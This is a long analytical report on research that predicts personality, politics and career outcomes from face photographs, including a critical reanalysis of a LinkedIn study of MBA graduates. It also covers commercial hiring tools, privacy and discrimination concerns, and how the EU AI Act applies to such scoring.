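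A model can use these cues to predict less visible attributes indirectly. In the survey, for example, fitness was correlated with employment, so a model that detects a heavy face can guess employment slightly better than chance. Personality could be predictable in the same way, with the model estimating weight or age and relying on a weak correlation between that estimate and the trait.

### One measurement of facial form

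While the survey tested many attributes against the whole image, Kosinski (2017) tested a single facial measurement, the width-to-height ratio. This is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the middle of the brow to the upper lip. One theory is that androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, both widen men's faces and make men more aggressive. The supporting studies were small. The ten prominent ones Kosinski describes had an average of 40 participants.

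The study started with more than two million Facebook profile pictures. Software kept only faces pointed at the camera with less than one degree of turn or tilt. An assistant then removed poor images and faces with an expression, which left 1,692 people with Big Five scores.

Two ways of measuring the ratio, five traits and two sexes gave 20 correlations. Only two were significant, −0.08 for women's extraversion and 0.09 for men's conscientiousness, and each appeared with only one way of measuring. Age accounted for part of both, because older people had higher ratios and described themselves as more conscientious and less extraverted. When Kosinski controlled for age, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.09 to 0.06 and the one for extraversion was no longer significant.

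The 95% intervals exclude correlations stronger than about 0.15 for any of the five traits. In a second analysis, of 136,485 people, the strongest correlation was 0.075, which lowers that limit to below 0.1. The results also contradict the hormone theory, because people with wider faces described themselves as slightly more agreeable rather than less, and the correlations were stronger in women than in men.

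Kosinski points out that the null result does not exclude a link with some other aspect of facial form or with a combination of features. A network can combine many weak cues from the nose, eyes and chin. The measurement was also noisy in the larger sample, where ratios from two photographs of the same person correlated at only 0.60. Correcting for this and for the questionnaire's unreliability raises one of the strongest correlations, for women's conscientiousness, from 0.075 to 0.10. Kosinski tested self-reports, so wide-faced men could still behave more aggressively than they admit, though he found no sign of it on any of 55 scales.

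### Shirt collars and smiles

*Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen, 2023) shows how to separate facial form from other cues in a network's predictions. The researchers trained networks to tell left-wing from right-wing candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections, using about 3,300 portraits that the candidates had supplied to the national broadcaster.

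The researchers removed several shortcuts before training. They cropped each picture to a square around the face, and converted it to greyscale because Danish parties use red and blue as political colours. They trained separate networks for men and women. They also excluded 118 candidates who did not appear to be of European origin, because such candidates were much more likely to belong to left-wing parties and a network could have used skin colour to predict their politics.

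The researchers made heat maps of the parts of each image that most influenced the network's output. For women, these parts were almost entirely in the face, but for men they included the shirt collar. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures more tightly and trained the network again, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. Guessing would be right half the time, so roughly a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing had come from outside the face. The exact share is uncertain because the test set had fewer than 500 pictures of men and women combined.

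Rasmussen and colleagues then checked whether the remaining predictions were related to expression or to facial form. Software rated how happy each face looked, and another network estimated how attractive people would find it. The researchers also measured men's facial width-to-height ratio as an index of masculinity.

| Cue | Correlation with predicted right-wing views, men | Correlation with predicted right-wing views, women |
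|---|---|---|
| Happy expression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attractiveness | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.11 |
| Width-to-height ratio | 0.02 (not significant) | not tested |

The clearest cue was a smile, and a candidate can smile for the photographer. But smiling had a correlation of only 0.17 with the network's predictions, which accounts for 3% of their variation, so most of what the network used remains unidentified. The correlation also doesn't prove that the network responded to the smile itself, because people who smile in photos might also raise their chins or be better lit.

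Removing the collars provided stronger evidence because it measured how changing the picture affected accuracy. Personality researchers could study the role of expression similarly by photographing each person both smiling and with a neutral face, then training a network on one set of pictures and testing it on the other.

### Physiognomy and the argument from accuracy

Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the form of the face or body, is thousands of years old. Andrews and colleagues trace it from Babylonian omens through Aristotle to the Swiss writer Lavater, who claimed in the 18th century that good people were handsome and bad people ugly. In the 19th century, the Italian Lombroso claimed to recognise "born criminals" by their facial structure. People used such theories to justify slavery and colonial rule, and the theories lost most of their scientific support after the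 Nazi period. Some computer scientists have nonetheless adopted the name, as in Jia, Tian and Fan's survey of automatic personality prediction from faces, *Physiognomy in New Era*.

The Greek physician Galen complained that physiognomists reported which features went with which characters without explaining why. In the 18th century, the German scientist Lichtenberg mocked Lavater's theory on the same grounds, asking whether a man would become spiteful if someone pressed his nose flat.

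Andrews and colleagues make a modern version of this argument about machine learning. They accept that the models can be accurate on new people and that this shows a robust pattern in the data. But in any data set, some patterns come from the world and others from how researchers collected and labelled the data. Several causes can usually explain the same pattern, so an accurate prediction can't confirm any one of them. A result supports one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under the first. A correlation of 0.24 is no less likely if a network uses age and head angle than if it uses bone structure.

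A 2018 study by Wang and Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from dating and social media pictures, with an accuracy of 81% for men and 71% for women. A preprint presented this as strong support for the theory that hormones in the womb shape both the face and sexual orientation. Later analysis suggested that the predictions were based on glasses, make-up, facial hair and, above all, the tilt of the head and the angle of the camera.

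Differences in head tilt may affect predictions even when the photographs are taken in a laboratory. In the 2024 study that predicted political orientation from expressionless faces, the most informative areas were the eyebrows, nostrils, corners of the mouth and edge of the jaw. Andrews and colleagues note that these areas change most in appearance when the head tips forward. Participants had received instructions on how to hold their chins, but small differences could have remained. Andrews and colleagues suggest having participants bite on a fixed bar to keep their heads in position, as some neuroscientists do.

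They also object to the idea that machine learning is more objective because it needs no theory. Mel Andrews develops this point in a later paper, *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), arguing that learning from data always requires assumptions. In studies of faces, these include decisions to crop out hair, ask for a neutral expression, or treat a questionnaire as a measure of personality. Researchers who don't state such assumptions are less likely to test them.

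### What each side establishes

Andrews and colleagues read the 2020 study by Kachur and colleagues as another case of treating accuracy as proof of a common cause. This reading has some basis, because Kachur and colleagues begin with genes and hormones, describe their aim as revealing personality from "static morphological facial features", and speculate that evolution made traits important for cooperation more visible in the face.

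But one of the critics' quotations is misleading. They write that Kachur and colleagues saw "a potential biological basis" for the association between faces and personality. In the original, the phrase refers to a general factor of personality. Kachur and colleagues also concede, largely in agreement with their critics, that they cannot separate facial features from the other cues in their photographs, "making it hard to draw any fundamental conclusions".

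The 2020 study shows a weak association between photographs and questionnaire scores, but it does not show that face shape contributes to it. The critics are right that higher accuracy on the same kind of photograph would not show this either, since better cameras, more smiles or a wider range of ages could also raise accuracy.

The critics reasonably argue that only biological evidence could confirm a biological mechanism. They go too far if they mean that predictions can't help the search for causes, because comparing accuracy under different conditions can eliminate other explanations, as the Danish study did with shirt collars. The critics also have not shown that facial form is irrelevant. In the Shanghai scans, shape alone still weakly predicted some traits, although that shape included slight expressions.

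Tkachenko and Jedidi argue that facial analysis can reveal private information whether it relies on biology, make-up or lighting. That is correct in principle, but their results suggest that the information is usually slight. Their predictions were no better than chance for 77% of the attributes, and they note that even an AUC of 0.8 would not prove that a particular person has an attribute. They are more concerned that employers or courts will use such weak signals to make decisions.

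What a prediction is based on also determines where it will work and whether people can avoid it. A model that relies on camera traces may give someone a different score when they buy a new phone. One that relies on poses may work on selfies but not on security footage, which Tkachenko and Jedidi expect to be less informative. People can change their expression or crop out a collar if they know these matter, but they can do little about the shape of their jaw.

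## Face-based scores and careers: the study of 96,000 MBA graduates

Few data sets contain both personality questionnaires and detailed career records. Two well-known studies of personality and earnings had only 828 and 5,025 participants. To get around this shortage, Guenzel and colleagues, at Wharton, Indiana University and Yale, computed Big Five scores, which they called the Photo Big 5, from LinkedIn photographs. They also expected photographs to be harder to fake than questionnaire answers, which job applicants have good reason to slant in their own favour.

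Guenzel and colleagues wrote a preliminary draft in November 2024 and a second draft, which has the detailed results, in March 2025. The abstract of their February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper reports the same main finding and adds that people tend to work in jobs that suit their scores.

### From LinkedIn profiles to trait scores

The researchers started with 235,930 people who graduated from full-time programmes at 110 leading US business schools between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 146,326 had a profile picture. The scoring software rejected a quarter of the pictures, such as when the face was too small or unevenly lit. The researchers then excluded people whose first job was abroad, which left 96,909 graduates (70,593 men and 26,316 women).

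Guenzel and colleagues got the scores from an updated version of Kachur and colleagues' face network, which its developers let them use through an online interface. The developers had retrained it on data from 128,453 people, about ten times as many as before. Guenzel and colleagues cite the accuracy of the 2020 version but give no figure for the updated one.

### The regression and the "desirable" personality

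For each outcome, the researchers ran a linear regression separately for men and women. For pay, it has the form

log(pay) = constant + school + graduation year + β₁A + β₂C + β₃E + β₄N + β₅O + controls + error

A, C, E, N and O are the five photo scores, measured in standard deviations from the average. Because pay is in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.017 means about 1.7% more pay for each standard deviation increase in a score. The school and year terms give each school and each year its own constant, which adjusts for differences in average pay between schools and between years.

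The researchers controlled for race, age at graduation and features of the photograph: attractiveness, apparent age, facial expression, glasses, blur, lighting adjustments and the probability of digital editing. Software estimated most of these, with some error. Correlations between the researchers' race categories and students' self-reports ranged from 0.51 for Hispanic to 0.77 for Black.

With all these controls, the coefficients for men's first pay after graduation are 0.5% for agreeableness, 0.4% for conscientiousness, 1.7% for extraversion, 0.4% for neuroticism and −0.6% for openness. The researchers multiply each man's five scores by these coefficients and add up the results. For a man who is one standard deviation above average in extraversion and openness, and average in the rest, the sum is 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1%. They then compare the average sum in the top fifth of men with the average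 in the bottom fifth.

"Desirable" therefore means associated with higher pay in this sample, which for men includes slightly higher neuroticism. The meaning changes with the outcome, so a higher extraversion score counts as desirable for pay but undesirable for school rank.

This method would put the top fifth ahead even if the five scores were random numbers, because the regression coefficients would still fit the data slightly. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that random scores would produce a gap in first pay of about 1.2% for men and 1.9% for women.

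### First pay

The table shows how the gap in first pay between the top and bottom fifths changes as the researchers add controls.

| Held constant | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Also attractiveness and other features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Also age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Also business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also occupation (376 categories) | 2.8% | 4.2% |

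These gaps are too large to be due to chance. For men, though, more than half of the gap disappears once the regression includes attractiveness, apparent age, expression and the other features of the photograph.

The traits most strongly associated with pay also differ between the top and bottom rows. For men, when only graduation year is controlled, agreeableness has the largest coefficient (2.5%) and extraversion's is only 0.4%. After all the controls except occupation are added, extraversion has by far the largest. Among women, extraversion goes from being associated with 1.0% lower pay to 1.4% higher pay. It is therefore misleading to describe the smaller gap as what remains of the larger one, because the two reflect different mixes of traits.

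### School rank, tenure and later pay

After controls, men in the top fifth had attended schools ranked 2.6 places higher than men in the bottom fifth. For women the difference was 6.6 places. News reports often give these differences as percentages of the average school rank (about 36 for men and 38 for women), which are 7.3% and 17.3%. Conscientiousness was associated with better schools in both sexes.

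The gaps in job tenure were larger. Men in the top fifth stayed at their first firm 0.9 years longer (20% of the average), and women stayed 1.5 years longer (37%). When the researchers averaged tenure over all the firms people worked for in their first five years, the gaps fell to about 8% for men and 12% for women. Some of the longer tenure may come from neglected profiles, because a person who stopped updating LinkedIn years ago still appears to be in their first job and has an old photograph. The controls for graduation year and apparent age only partly correct for this.

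Guenzel and colleagues report that the scores also predict how much pay grew between the first job and the fifth year, with gaps of 2.2% for men and 2.4% for women. Random scores would have produced gaps of about 1.7% and 2.5%, so these results are very weak evidence for men and no evidence for women. The gaps in seniority are also small, at 0.08 and 0.10 of a level on a seven-level scale.

### How much the scores explain

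Without controls, the five scores explain 0.1% of the variance in school rank among men and 1.2% among women. The gaps in the table imply that the scores explain roughly 0.3% of the variance in starting pay for men and 0.5% for women when controlling only for graduation year, and about 0.1% for both when school and the other controls are included. Someone using the scores to guess which of two graduates of the same sex and year was better paid would be right about 52% of the time.

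The researchers acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained, but argue that school rank also explains little and employers still use it. The 2026 abstract describes the scores' predictive power as comparable to that of race, attractiveness and educational background. The comparison with education is weak. In the March 2025 results, adding school rank to the other controls raised the explained variance in pay from 10.0% to 15.2% for men and from 14.6% to 20.9% for women. These increases are around fifty times what the photo scores contribute.

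The comparison with attractiveness is also uneven, because the researchers set the 4.3% gap between men in the top and bottom fifths of photo scores against the 1.4% difference associated with one standard deviation of attractiveness. In a normal distribution, the top and bottom fifths are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, and over that distance attractiveness would be associated with a 3.9% difference. For women, the difference is clearly larger for photo scores than for attractiveness, at 4.7% against 2.0%.

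The comparison with race is arithmetically correct. With the same controls, Black men earned 3.5% less than White men and Black women 7.3% less than White women, so the photo gap is larger than the racial gap for men and about two-thirds as large for women. However, it compares the extremes of the photo-based scale with the averages of two whole racial groups.

### Estimated pay and late photographs

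The study uses estimated salaries rather than actual ones. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimates pay from job title, firm, location, experience and seniority, using sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Two people with the same job at the same firm and similar experience therefore get similar estimates, even if one negotiated a much higher salary.

The pay results can therefore show only that people with certain scores hold the kinds of jobs that usually pay more. The study does not control for location, which affects the pay estimate, so a score that was slightly more common in New York than in Tennessee would seem to predict pay. The results for school rank and tenure do not depend on the pay estimate.

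Most of the career outcomes may have influenced the photographs used to predict them. The researchers collected the data in 2023. Men were 29.7 years old on average when they graduated, but software estimated their average age in the photographs at 34.4. For women, the figures were 28.7 and 30.4. Many of the photographs must have been taken after people had entered business school and started their first job after graduating. A well-paid graduate can afford a professional portrait, and some employers arrange one.

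Pay might change personality. *A bigger paycheck tends to come with personality changes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 11 long-running studies with up to 134,515 workers. Rises in pay tended to precede small gains in conscientiousness and emotional stability and slight falls in agreeableness and extraversion. These changes could not explain the main result for pay, because the better-paid graduates had higher extraversion scores.

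A smaller sample of 1,374 students at several top programmes provides a partial check. Guenzel and colleagues obtained the students' administrative records and directory photographs, which were on average eight years older than the LinkedIn ones. Among the 1,100 students they matched to a LinkedIn profile, the gap in starting pay was 22% for men and about 16% for women. They consider this similar to their main result.

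But random scores would give gaps of roughly 14% and 18% in samples this small (883 men and 217 women), so the result for women is no better than chance and the result for men is only suggestive. The analysis also mixed directory and LinkedIn pictures. Researchers could settle the question of timing by following the same graduates' careers from 2023 onwards.

### Whether the scores measure personality

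Some of the students probably took a personality test, although the LinkedIn sample as a whole did not. In slides from February 2025, Guenzel and colleagues compare photo scores with survey scores and report average correlations of 0.166 for 544 men and 0.186 for 380 women. They do not identify the respondents, but the comparison appears in the part about top MBA programmes. The March 2025 draft omits the comparison.

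The correlations of 0.17 and 0.19 between the photo and survey scores are the most direct evidence on whether the photo scores work for such people. They are somewhat lower than the average of 0.24 in the original Russian-speaking sample, and they mean that a photo score shares about 3% of its variance with the survey score.

If the photo scores were related to pay only through the traits in the survey, those traits would have to correlate with pay much more strongly than the photo scores do. Treating the five traits as one combined score and dividing the photo scores' correlations with pay by 0.166 and 0.186 gives a required correlation of roughly 0.3 for men and 0.4 for women when only graduation year is controlled. Personality would then explain 10% to 16% of the variance in pay, two to three times what school rank adds. With all the controls except occupation, the required correlation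 is just under 0.2, which is more plausible. Most of the pay gap found without those controls therefore probably comes from something other than personality.

Some correlations between the scores also have opposite signs for men and women. Conscientiousness and openness correlate at 0.64 among men and −0.31 among women, while agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at −0.30 among men and 0.51 among women. It is unlikely that conscientious men are unusually open-minded and conscientious women unusually closed-minded. A separate network scores each sex, so the same trait name may stand for a different mixture of cues in men and women.

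Guenzel and colleagues defend the scores partly by comparing their coefficients with those from earlier questionnaire-based studies. In both, conscientiousness goes with better academic results and extraversion with worse ones. This comparison gives the scores some support, but it is a lenient test. Agreeableness predicts better schools for men and worse schools for women, and each result matches one of two earlier studies that disagree with each other. Conscientiousness and extraversion are the leading traits for men's pay, as they were for job performance in a 1991 review, but only in the version of the analysis with every control except school. With fewer controls, agreeableness leads, and with school added, conscientiousness is no longer significant.

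The study also cites agreement between photographs of the same person. For 273 people with both a directory and a LinkedIn picture, an increase of one point in the first score was associated with an increase of 0.57 to 0.69 points in the second. This agreement is substantial for pictures eight years apart, some of them in black and white. But as with the original network, consistent scores do not necessarily measure personality.

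The researchers add that the slopes rise to between 0.93 and 0.96 if the fitted line has to pass through zero. These higher slopes are not evidence that the two sets of scores are related. All the scores cluster around 0.5, so any line from zero through the middle of the cluster has a slope near 1. Two unrelated sets of scores with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12 would give a slope of 0.95.

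To check the effect of smiling, the researchers scored laboratory photographs of 65 people with neutral and happy faces. The variance in scores within each person was less than a third of the variance between people. Expression therefore affected the scores less than differences between people did, but it may still influence weak associations, such as those with pay.

The photo-based personality scores correlated weakly with grades and admission test scores, averaging 0.06 in absolute size for men and 0.09 for women. The largest correlations were between women's quantitative test scores and their photo-based scores for extraversion (−0.30) and agreeableness (−0.28). The researchers conclude that the photo scores add information that grades lack. Weak correlations with grades are necessary for that conclusion but don't prove it, because a meaningless score would also correlate weakly with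 grades.

### Employers also look at faces

The scores could predict careers without measuring personality. Admissions officers and recruiters meet applicants, and many will have seen the profile picture first. If they favour applicants who look confident or sociable, and the network gives those applicants high extraversion scores, the scores will correlate with better jobs even if those applicants are no more extraverted than anyone else.

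The controls only partly address this. The attractiveness software estimates how good-looking someone is, which is different from looking competent, friendly or energetic. The regression doesn't control for weight, although Tkachenko and Jedidi found signs of it in face photographs. Adding race to the regression for school rank changed the coefficient for men's agreeableness from −0.3 to 0.6 places, so the scores are clearly related to race. Because the race categories contain errors, controlling for them cannot remove all of race's influence, including any effect of racial discrimination.

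Guenzel and colleagues (2026) report that people sort into occupations where their traits are valued, and earn more when their traits fit the work. This finding is ambiguous in the same way. Outgoing people may well choose sales, but sales managers may also choose people who look outgoing, and either would produce this pattern.

Guenzel and his co-authors list other people's reactions as one possible link between face and personality, and leave it to other researchers to identify the mechanism. If strangers rated the photographs for apparent extraversion and competence, researchers could check whether the scores still predict careers among people who make the same impression. They could also study jobs for which the employer never sees the applicant's face.

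### Supporters and critics

The study drew wide attention. *Face Value?*, a note to employers from the law firm DBL Law, mentions an article in The Economist on whether companies should use facial analysis to help decide whom to hire.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of Guenzel and colleagues' paper. The blogger had read the paper, "was impressed", and called it "somewhat of a comeback for physiognomy". The physiognomy claim goes further than the evidence, because the study does not separate the effect of facial structure from that of the rest of the photograph, or the effect of personality from that of how others treat people based on their faces.

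Critics compared the study to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Futurism used the headline *Phun With Phrenology*, and the writer Cory Doctorow tagged his *Business school professors trained an AI to judge workers' personalities* (2025) with "digital phrenology" and "race science".

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* objected more specifically that a proprietary model had estimated the pay and that nobody in the sample had taken a personality test to confirm the scores. The first objection is correct, and the second is a fair criticism of the March 2025 draft, though the survey comparison in the slides weakens it. Neither rules out a small statistical association between the scores and careers, which the sample is large enough to establish.

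Gizmodo also accused the researchers of concluding that the technique was discriminatory and then using it anyway. The researchers say they are studying a practice that companies may adopt regardless, and are not advocating its use to screen applicants. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that society needs "to be mindful of how this technology is applied."

Guenzel and colleagues' own abstracts had encouraged the misunderstanding. Their November 2024 version called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", and the March 2025 draft kept the phrase. *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, an abstract for the same project under another title, also presented the measure as one that firms could widely adopt for hiring and promotion. The 2026 abstract drops this language, describes the benefits as academic, and mentions screening by industry only as an ethical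 concern.

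## Use, ethics and law

### What the accuracy means for one applicant

Accuracy figures describe whole samples, but an employer has to decide about individual applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer invites the 100 with the highest photo scores for some trait. If the scores were unrelated to the trait, about 10 of those 100 would be in the top tenth of applicants on it. At Kachur and colleagues' average correlation of 0.24, about 19 would be. At their highest correlation, 0.36 for conscientiousness in men, about 25 would be.

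This calculation is original to this report. It assumes that photo and questionnaire scores jointly follow a normal distribution, and it treats the questionnaire score as the true trait. The top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The share is therefore the probability that both scores exceed this cutoff, divided by 0.1, the probability that the photo score does. The table gives results per 100 people invited. Its second row uses roughly the correlation that Guenzel and colleagues found between photo and survey scores.

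| Correlation | In the top tenth on the trait | Below the median | In the bottom tenth | Average trait score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 16 | 38 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 0.24 | 19 | 33 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 0.36 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 0.63 |

The last column best supports the employer's case. At a correlation of 0.24, the people invited average 0.42 standard deviations above the average applicant, which is a real gain for a firm that hires thousands. The other columns show the effect on individual applicants. A third of those invited are below the median, and 81 of the 100 applicants who are truly in the top tenth are rejected.

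Photo scores would probably be less accurate in real hiring. People who apply for sales jobs are likely to be more extraverted than average and more alike in extraversion. If their scores vary only four-fifths as much as those in the test sample, a correlation of 0.24 falls to about 0.19. Employers also care about a trait mainly because it may predict good work. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with job performance. A photo score that correlates at 0.36 with conscientiousness, and is otherwise unrelated to performance, would correlate with performance at 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.07.

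### Products and tests

The best-known commercial case is HireVue, an American company that sells recorded video interviews. Its software assessed applicants' facial expressions along with what they said, so it was closer to the video models described earlier than to a network that scores one photograph. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission accusing HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices, including falsely denying that it used facial recognition (EPIC, 2019). According to EPIC (2021), HireVue had said its tools could measure "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

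HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It had dropped the feature in March 2020, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. HireVue said its analysis of language had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value", and it also acknowledged the public outcry. The technical reason is plausible, since most of the accuracy in the Japanese self-introduction videos also came from voice and words. An employer who already has an applicant's answers should ask how much the face adds to them, since HireVue's own research apparently found that it added very little.

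Retorio, a German company, has sold Big Five profiles computed from videos of job applicants. In 2021 the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested the software by changing an actress's appearance and background. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that glasses lowered her conscientiousness score, a headscarf made her neuroticism score much lower, and a bookshelf behind her improved her results. None of these things changes a person's personality, so if her performances were otherwise the same, the differences in her results were errors.

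Retorio replied that "just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account". Interviewers may do this, but a main selling point of such software is that it avoids their prejudices. Retorio's *AI video interview* advertises a profile that shows how well someone fits a team "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". Retorio's *Invitation / preparation*, which advises applicants, calls the AI objective and states that background and appearance "are not factored into the evaluation". This advice contradicts the reply if both refer to the same version of the software, but neither page is dated, so they may describe a different one.

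Faception, an Israeli company that sells face analysis for security, makes the boldest claims. Andrews and colleagues note that it advertised a single tool to defence contractors as able to predict "pedophilia," "terrorism," and "bingo playing." Terrorists are so rare that even a fairly accurate tool would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged as one. If one person in 100,000 is a terrorist, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of terrorists and 90% of everyone else, only about one in 11,000 of the people it flags is a terrorist.

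Other commercial face analysis has had more limited aims. Tkachenko and Jedidi describe an Amazon service that estimates age, gender and emotional expression, and a system in American shopping malls that estimates customers' age, gender and ethnicity for advertising.

By late 2026, employers could get personality scores without a specialised product. The general vision-language models that Kang and colleagues tested in May 2026 can rate a person's Big Five traits from a video, though many did little better than a method that gives everyone the same scores. The developers of the 2020 face network had let Guenzel and colleagues use an updated version through an online interface. Retorio describes its product as a training platform but says clients also use it to screen video applications.

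The number of employers that score faces is unknown. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* gives an estimate that 90% of employers use some automated system to prioritise, rank or reject candidates, but this includes systems that don't score faces. It also points out that applicants can't see how the software weighs their applications, so someone with a low face score would probably never learn of it.

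### Consent and the myPersonality data

People post a profile picture so that friends or colleagues can recognise them, and they have usually not agreed to its use for estimating their neuroticism. According to Tkachenko and Jedidi, companies already collect public face photographs in bulk, and this practice is a legal grey area in the United States. An applicant can decline to fill in a questionnaire but cannot stop anyone from estimating their personality from a picture that is already public.

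Automated scoring goes further than a recruiter's glance at a photograph, because a recruiter doesn't usually record a neuroticism score or compute one for every graduate of 110 business schools. This difference weakens the strongest reply to the privacy objection, which is that people have always drawn conclusions from faces and nobody needs permission to look at a photograph. Low accuracy weakens the objection in one respect, because a score that explains 6% of the variance reveals little about anyone. But the score can still harm someone if an employer treats them as neurotic because of it.

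Problems can remain even when researchers ask for consent, as the history of myPersonality shows. This Facebook app was the source of the pictures in the 2017 studies by Segalin and colleagues and by Kosinski. David Stillwell started it in 2007 to give people free feedback on a personality test. About six million people took the tests, and nearly half agreed to share data from their Facebook profiles for research. The researchers removed names and gave other academics and some companies access to the data.

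Facebook suspended the myPersonality app in April 2018, during its review of apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved a different personality app. In May, *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password for the myPersonality data had been publicly available online for about four years. Facebook banned the app in August, saying that its developers had refused an audit and had shared data with only limited protections, and said it would notify about four million people.

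Removing names from profile pictures does little to protect people's privacy, because their faces can still identify them. The people who consented could hardly have foreseen what researchers would do with the pictures, since the app began years before neural networks made such analysis practical. A model trained on volunteers can also score people who never consented, including those who refused to take part in the research.

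### Error and discrimination

All selection methods make mistakes, but a widely used face model would repeat its mistakes about the same people. Kachur and colleagues' network gave similar scores to different photographs of the same person, so an applicant who scores low with one employer would tend to score low with every employer using the model. If ten employers each invite a tenth of applicants and make unrelated mistakes, an average applicant has a 65% chance of at least one invitation, compared with 10% if all ten use the same model and the same photograph.

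Discrimination is a separate objection, because a model could be equally accurate for two groups and still favour one of them. For example, it might score one ethnic group slightly lower for reasons unrelated to personality, such as how cameras render darker skin. Selecting only the top tenth magnifies the difference. If the gap is 0.3 standard deviations and 10% of the favoured group pass, only 5.7% of the other group do. US federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's is a warning sign of discrimination. At the same cutoff, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is enough to produce such a rate, and it could easily go unnoticed in a report of average accuracy.

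Guenzel and colleagues' photo scores were related to race, so the risk is more than theoretical. In the Bavarian test, a headscarf improved a score, but a tool that reacts to religious dress at all gives applicants of different faiths different results. Kachur and colleagues trained separate networks for men and women, but this doesn't settle how an employer should compare a man's score with a woman's.

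Disability has received less attention. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and facial paralysis can make a smile uneven or impossible. If a network has learned to associate a slight smile with agreeableness, its agreeableness scores may be wrong for people with these conditions. These people are too few to affect accuracy in a general sample, so a vendor would have to test the model on them specifically.

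### Features people cannot change

Some critics would object even to an accurate and unbiased score, because rejecting someone for the shape of their jaw penalizes them for something they did not choose and cannot change.

Employers sometimes select on characteristics that people can't change when the job requires them, such as eyesight in pilots. An accountant's work doesn't depend on the shape of their jaw, which would serve only as a statistical sign of personality, and an applicant who is an exception to the statistics has no way of showing it. This objection depends on what the network detects, which is still unknown. If it mostly detects lighting and head angle, applicants can change their scores, but the employer would then be selecting people for how well their photographs were taken.

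Another objection is that scoring applicants on facial structure could weaken their incentive to become more reliable, because the score would stay the same however much their habits improved. The effect depends on how much weight employers give the score. Using it only to break ties between applicants would hardly discourage anyone, but using it to decide who gets an interview could, particularly if the applicants are young and have little work experience to show instead.

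### The case for using the scores

Supporters can argue that scoring photographs is fast and cheap. A program scores a photograph in a fraction of a second, while a full questionnaire takes several minutes and many people never finish long forms. The employer may already have the picture. If a score costs almost nothing, even a small average improvement could be worth having. But this argument counts only the employer's costs and leaves out the harm to others, most of which falls on the 81 strong applicants in every 100 who are turned away.

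A better argument for scoring faces is that applicants can't easily fake them, whereas on a questionnaire they can simply agree that they are hard-working. University of Zurich's *New article comparing selection interview formats* describes a simulated hiring study of 211 people who took personality interviews face to face, by video and in writing. The wish to look good affected scores from written interviews most and face-to-face interviews least. Faking is a real problem for written answers, but the study suggests that employers can reduce it by talking to applicants instead of scoring their faces.

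The photo score would measure job applicants' conscientiousness better than a questionnaire only if applicants faked their answers heavily. The score correlates at no more than about 0.36 with the answers people give when they have little reason to lie, so applicants' questionnaire answers would have to correlate with their honest ones at less than that. An employer could check this by comparing applicants' answers with those they give later, when nothing depends on them.

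Applicants who know about photo scores can also manipulate them. About 18% of the variance in Kachur and colleagues' predicted scores was between photographs of the same person. If the scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, photographs of the same person have a standard deviation of about 0.42. Someone who tried ten pictures and submitted the best would gain about 1.54 times that on average, or 0.65. By this rough calculation, ten attempts would raise an applicant from the 74th percentile to the 90th, which is high enough to be invited in the example above. The photographs in the study followed strict instructions, so freely chosen or edited pictures would probably leave more room for improvement.

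Employers can remove photographs from applications, which costs nothing and eliminates recruiters' errors in judging them without adding the software's. This would also address supporters' fair criticism that recruiters form impressions from photographs anyway and may be both less accurate and more prejudiced than the software.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans a few practices and imposes duties on those who sell or use "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets that list, but they do not bind the courts.

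None of the provisions mentions the Big Five. Whether the Act covers a personality score therefore depends mostly on what the score is for.

| Provision | Does it cover Big Five scores from a photograph? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar attributes from biometric data | No, unless the system also infers one of these | 2 February 2025 |
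| Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Probably not, unless the system also reports emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk: biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes | No, because personality is not on the list of attributes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: emotion recognition | Probably not, unless the system also reports emotions | 2 December 2027 |
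| High-risk: recruitment and selection | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: managing workers | Yes, if the scores affect promotion, dismissal or the allocation of tasks | 2 December 2027 |

A program that sorts people into introverts and extraverts by their faces appears to be a biometric categorisation system under the Act. The Act's definition of biometric data includes facial images and, unlike the one in EU data protection law, doesn't require that the data can identify someone. But according to the European Commission, biometric categorisation is high-risk only if it sorts people by attributes that data protection law treats as sensitive, such as ethnic origin, health and genetic data. The draft gives the example of a shop that infers customers' gender from their typing to personalise advertising, and concludes that this is not high-risk. Inferring their extraversion from a photograph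 for the same purpose seems not to be high-risk either.

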